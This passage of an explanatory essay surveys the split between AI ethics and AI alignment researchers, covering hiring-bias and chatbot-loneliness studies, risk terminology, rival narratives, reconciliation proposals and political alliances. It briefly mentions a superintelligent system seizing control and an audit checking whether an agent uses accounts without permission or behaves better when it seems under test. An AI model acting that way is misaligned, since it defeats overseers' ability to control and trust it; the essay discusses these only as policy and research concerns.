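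A common safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people choosing between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time.

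Morris argues that models should be compared with human decision makers, who are also biased and are harder to audit. That is a good reason to audit models. But the people in this experiment showed no racial preference until the AI introduced one, so adding a human reviewer may do little to correct a biased system. Neither experiment shows how many real applicants have missed out on a job this way, and the models An and colleagues tested are now old.

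Piper's definition of ethics as mostly "privacy and bias" also left out emotional dependence on chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, though, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

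This harm can occur without unfair training data or a bad actor. A companion chatbot can give a lonely user exactly what he asks for every evening and still leave him worse off after a year. This is a problem for both camps, since the alignment camp itself describes its goal as "getting AI to do what people want".

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" have stopped working

People often describe the ethics camp as working on near-term harms and the alignment camp as working on long-term ones. Häggström argued in 2024 against using these terms. The most respected forecast of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and forecasters who lived closer to San Francisco tended to give shorter ones. It is confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen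 this decade.

Calling a possible catastrophe "long-term" means taking a side in a dispute about when it might happen. A skeptic can reply that the experts may be wrong and that living near San Francisco doesn't qualify anyone to predict the date, but the date would still be in dispute. "Near-term" has the opposite fault, because it suggests that the harm will soon be over. Discrimination in hiring has lasted for generations, and software could easily keep it going for another.

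The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) makes a more useful distinction in *Two types of AI existential risk*. A *decisive* risk is that a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. An *accumulative* risk is that many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to cope, until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.

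An accumulative catastrophe might go like this. Cheap fake audio and video lead people to distrust even real recordings. Automated hiring and benefits systems wrongly reject many people, who then stop trusting public institutions. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies lay off experienced staff and come to depend on the same few AI models. Then criminals use AI to attack the power grids of several countries at once. Many people think the official warnings are fake, the engineers who could have run the grids by hand are gone, and governments blame each other. Food and medicine run short, and a war begins that nobody can stop.

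No single system in this story is superintelligent or has goals of its own. The scenario depends on each kind of damage lasting long enough to make the next one worse. If trust recovered within a year and the power companies hired their engineers back, the harms would not accumulate. This dependence is also the scenario's weak point as an *existential* risk. Societies have recovered from plagues, famines and world wars, so a list of serious harms is not enough without a reason to think this collapse would be permanent.

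Still, on Kasirzadeh's account, some of the ethics camp's work could reduce the risk of catastrophe without anyone changing what they study. The account doesn't imply that every biased model threatens civilization, but ethics researchers have never needed that claim to justify their work, since a woman wrongly refused a loan has a legitimate complaint even if the refusal doesn't add to the risk of catastrophe.

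### AI as a normal technology

Both futures in Piper's essay are frightening, and neither leaves much room for the view that AI will be very important but will change the world slowly. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

Their argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which people tend to confuse. Narayanan's slide presentation of the thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives large language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation, which turns an invention into a product. During diffusion, individuals start making simple apps with AI, and much later whole industries reorganize around it. A breakthrough in invention doesn't make a hospital rewrite its procedures any faster. METR's time horizons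 mostly measure invention, which is one reason they can rise steeply while Naam finds much shorter horizons inside companies.

The thesis doesn't depend on AI being disappointing. When interest in it surged after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the essay's companion piece, called the surge strange and suggested that some of the new supporters hadn't understood the thesis. The thesis is also compatible with regulating AI. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, so an ethics researcher could accept all of it and carry on working.

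Morris thinks the view underestimates the speed of change. She cites Anthropic's decision to withhold a Mythos model because it had found so many critical security flaws, and AI companies' open attempts to use AI to improve AI. The reply *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The thesis could be popular for that reason and still be true.

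Kapoor and Narayanan had adjusted their emphasis by November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect people and organizations to determine how quickly AI has effects. They want governments to make society better at absorbing shocks, which would also help against an accumulative catastrophe.

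### Where Piper's two futures fit among four

Morris sorts public talk about AI into four common narratives, based on whether the speaker is for or against AI (valence), whether they think it works well (effectiveness), and how fast they expect it to improve and spread (trajectory).

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Who Morris places there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman |
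| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Piper's alignment future belongs under Morris's doom narrative, but the fit is imperfect. In 2022 Piper thought AI was weak and would become strong, possibly over decades, while in the doom narrative AI is strong and improving rapidly. Her warning was also conditional. The doom category already covers a very wide range of opinion. Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe at nearly 100%, while Morris acknowledges that some who signed the 2023 statement on extinction may have meant only that the risk was above zero.

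The ethics camp's future fits much worse. Morris puts worries about biased hiring and policing under denial, together with the belief that AI works badly and will improve slowly. She sees a conflict between saying that AI is ineffective and saying that companies will adopt it too fast, but both can be true, because a company may buy a bad screening tool if it is cheap and rejected applicants never find out why they were turned down. Many of the ethics camp's worries also assume that AI works. Face recognition threatens protesters more when it identifies all of them correctly than when it keeps making mistakes. Someone who fears accurate face recognition has a negative view of AI, thinks it is effective and expects it to spread quickly. Morris's grid counts that as doom, even if the person has never thought about extinction.

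Morris cites Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 work as an example of denial and their 2025 essay as an example of normalcy. Their position of November 2026 fits neither box, because it combines rapid technical progress with slow social change. Morris's three questions can describe that combination because they separate the pace of the technology from the pace of its adoption and impact, but the grid loses this distinction by merging effectiveness and every kind of speed into a single axis.

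## Attempts to bring the two camps together

People were trying to reconcile the two camps years before Piper's essay. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed instead distinguishing people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from those who develop it to benefit society, which would place both of Piper's camps in the same group.

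A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in a two-page article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, that it is a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up now for problems like privacy could affect how the long-term problems turn out. Researchers on present problems could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who work on long-term ones. The article gives each camp a good reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't explain what they disagree about.

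### Taking "near" and "long" apart

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the vocabulary was partly responsible for the divide. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate things that each vary by degree: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

Police cameras that recognize faces are closer to the "long-term" end on three of the four scales, although most people would call them a near-term issue because the technology already exists. If a generation grows up expecting the police to know where everyone is, the effect on privacy could last for many decades. That effect is also uncertain and possibly very large.

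Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that researchers neglect the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI. They say most of their own research is in this area, so they have some stake in the conclusion. Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative catastrophe, published five years later, is also in this area.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels make people talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey of experts who didn't expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was whether anyone can do useful work on the problem today. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought they couldn't, and compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

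They advise saying which of the four matters you mean, stating your assumptions and finding out what the other side assumes. This would clear up misunderstandings like Etzioni's but would do less about the remaining disagreements, some of which are moral. Someone who thinks we should help the worst-off people first will choose different work from someone who gives future generations equal weight, and evidence about AI will not settle that disagreement.

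### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest leaving such disagreements unresolved. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is hard to resolve. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

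Stix and Maas base their argument for cooperating on the history of other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to get politicians to take responsible development seriously. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. The third case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity usually works, but it is plausible that politicians who see experts fighting could treat them as interest groups and stop listening to either side.

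Outside audits are one policy the two camps could agree on. For example, a law could require companies that sell AI agents for screening job applicants to have an independent auditor test each agent before release and once a year afterwards. The auditor would publish the results and check that the company had fixed any serious fault.

For the ethics camp, the auditor tests the agent for discrimination, using the same kind of paired applications that would expose a biased credit model. The auditor also addresses the alignment camp's concerns by testing what the agent does without exact instructions for a job. This test gives the agent long tasks in a closed copy of the company's systems and checks whether it uses accounts without permission or behaves better when it seems to be under test.

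For both tests, the auditor needs the legal right to access the model and publish her findings, and the company must not be able to dismiss her for an unwelcome one. A company that dislikes audits will fight these protections, so the camps can help each other by defending them. An ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy still gets her discrimination test, and loses nothing if the auditor also runs the other one.

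The agreement weakens when money is short. If the auditors could examine only 20 systems a year and the legislature extended the law to all AI, the alignment camp would want to audit the 20 most capable models, including some that companies use only internally. The ethics camp would want to audit the 20 systems that make decisions about the most people, and many of those might be simple scoring programs. The camps could also disagree about what to publish. If an auditor learns how to make a model help with a biological weapon, there is a strong case for keeping the method secret, but keeping a finding of discrimination secret would not help the people who were turned down.

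Stix and Maas foresee this kind of breakdown, warning that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits in advance. An early deal may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. A careless one may settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which everyone can sign without changing anything, instead of a certification scheme with named tests.

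### Are there really two camps?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, cite Piper's essay but reject the two-camp picture as a "false binary". In an earlier version, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), they described the conflict as "identity-based". They fear that people will begin to choose their opinions about AI to match their group. Fewer people would then hold a mixture of views, and people with mixed views are best placed to explain each side to the other.

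They do find real differences, the most basic being how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. The camps also tend to have different values. Alignment researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two fields have also often had little contact. The ethics camp believes developers can choose what they build and should answer for it, while the alignment camp gives more weight to competition and geopolitics, which no single developer controls.

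The phrase "false binary" is a little strong for two groups that differ in all these ways. It accurately describes people, since many combine views from both lists, but it is wrong if it suggests that the dispute over uncontrollable AI is mostly imaginary.

Bristow and colleagues write that both camps "aspire to ethical and responsible development of AI", which is the sort of agreement Stix and Maas warn about. Bristow and colleagues also write that both camps doubt technology companies take ethics seriously, citing Piper's essay, which had only loose survey evidence for this. A more useful piece of common ground is that both camps expect early design mistakes to be hard to reverse. This gives them a shared reason to want rules now, even if they have different mistakes in mind.

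Bristow and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Build institutions that cover all the concerns, with a separate team for each.
2. Bring people from different fields and backgrounds into joint projects.
3. Test disputed claims where possible.
4. Say so publicly when you agree with the other side or disagree with your own.
5. Where appropriate, give the public a say through democratic processes.

The studies of the crowding-out claim are a good example of testing, and Arvind Narayanan followed the fourth piece of advice when he said he had been wrong about distraction. It is harder to judge from the outside whether attempts to build broad institutions have worked. On paper, Britain did roughly what Bristow and colleagues suggest when, in 2025, one body took responsibility for security and other parts of the same department kept responsibility for bias, but an organization chart doesn't show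 whether both teams have money and influence. OpenAI and Meta paid for or ran some of the democratic processes, which is unlikely to reassure people whose main worry is the power of such companies.

Some people reject attempts to bring the camps together because they see nothing of value on the other side. Bristow and colleagues believe that such people are a minority, but offer no survey to support this. Some ethics researchers would cooperate if the alignment camp admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Alignment researchers could admit this without giving up their argument, since a warning can be true and also work as advertising.

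The subject was touchy enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and thanked the people who had commented on drafts without naming them.

Others have divided the debate into more than two camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) adds people who care mainly about revenue or national security. Piper herself later described four views in a Vox article, "Four different ways of understanding AI—and its risks". The article is listed in Reason's *Kelsey Piper* (2025), the notes to a February interview that covered ideological bias in AI models as well as superintelligence and mass unemployment. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a September guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides. Its illustration puts Timnit Gebru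 beside Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Trump's adviser David Sacks and the populist Steve Bannon.

A longer list of factions describes public debate better, because politicians and investors now take part in it. It is less informative about researchers, and one can try to measure whether they still form two groups.

### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled a paper "safety" (their term for the alignment camp's field) if it matched only safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They labeled authors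 in the same way, based on their papers. Finally, they linked coauthors, using only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

The researchers report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. They also counted the steps between authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, Ana is two steps from Chloe. They found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. They conclude that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural".

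If the same people had paired up at random, roughly half of the collaborations would have stayed within a group, so the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found is high. The random baseline can be worked out from the figures they give for each group, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These imply that of every 1,000 collaborations they counted, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two.

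But the labels and the collaborations come from the same papers. Suppose a student publishes two papers on fairness, both with her supervisor. Those papers make her an ethics author and push her supervisor's label toward ethics too. The study then counts their partnership as evidence that ethics authors work with each other. Shuffling the labels can't correct for this, because it breaks the link between an author's label and her papers. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers she wrote without the collaborator in question.

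The treatment of mixed authors, who make up 51% of the authors in the network, is also a problem. The percentages are consistent only if everyone counted belongs to one of two groups. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But under their rule, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would have affected both their labels. The collaborations that cross the divide must involve some mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side.

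The keywords are also imprecise. "Explainability" counts as safety and "transparency" as ethics, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could fall under either. Among hand-labeled papers, the ethics keywords matched 56% of those they should have excluded, and the safety keywords matched 41%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers but didn't change how the rest were labeled. Random errors like these usually make a divide look smaller than it is, so they are less worrying than the circular labels.

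The figures on distance are weaker evidence of a divide than they first appear. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs were connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs that cross the divide and 15.0% of ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between crossing pairs and the average for pairs within a group was one percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant.

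Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration is typical of a co-authorship network with a few very prolific members. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share fell to zero, as it did with shuffled labels.

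These objections do little to weaken one simpler finding, that only 609 of the papers (9.5%) matched both sets of keywords. Researchers often have some contact with both subjects, but they seldom combine them in one paper. The study leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, so it may miss some papers that combine the two.

To produce more such papers, Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. They also propose auditing models for bias with tools for looking inside them, which is close to the common ground Piper identified in 2022. They suggest conference sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, but this seems less well aimed because many ethics researchers are already computer scientists.

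### Cooperation in politics

Political alliances are less demanding than joint research. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The AI Now Institute opposed the ban, and so did the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter AI Now had criticized two years earlier. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Trump attempted much the same ban by executive order in December, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

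This was close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. The ban threatened both Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and state bills on the most advanced models, so each camp could oppose it for its own reasons. It also helped that the allies could fight the ban without agreeing on what a good AI law would contain.

Such alliances now extend beyond the two camps. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, written for journalists new to the subject, micheljusten notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side of an AI bill.

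The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence was harder for the ethics camp to support. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Anyone who signs appears to accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect, which Gebru and Bender deny. A critic who shares their view might still want companies to stop *trying* to build it, but her signature would not show that this view was her reason.

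The details of state laws on the most capable models raise the same difficulty. Both camps have reason to want protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies, but a law that covers only reports of catastrophic risks would not protect an ethics researcher in Gebru's position at Google in 2020.
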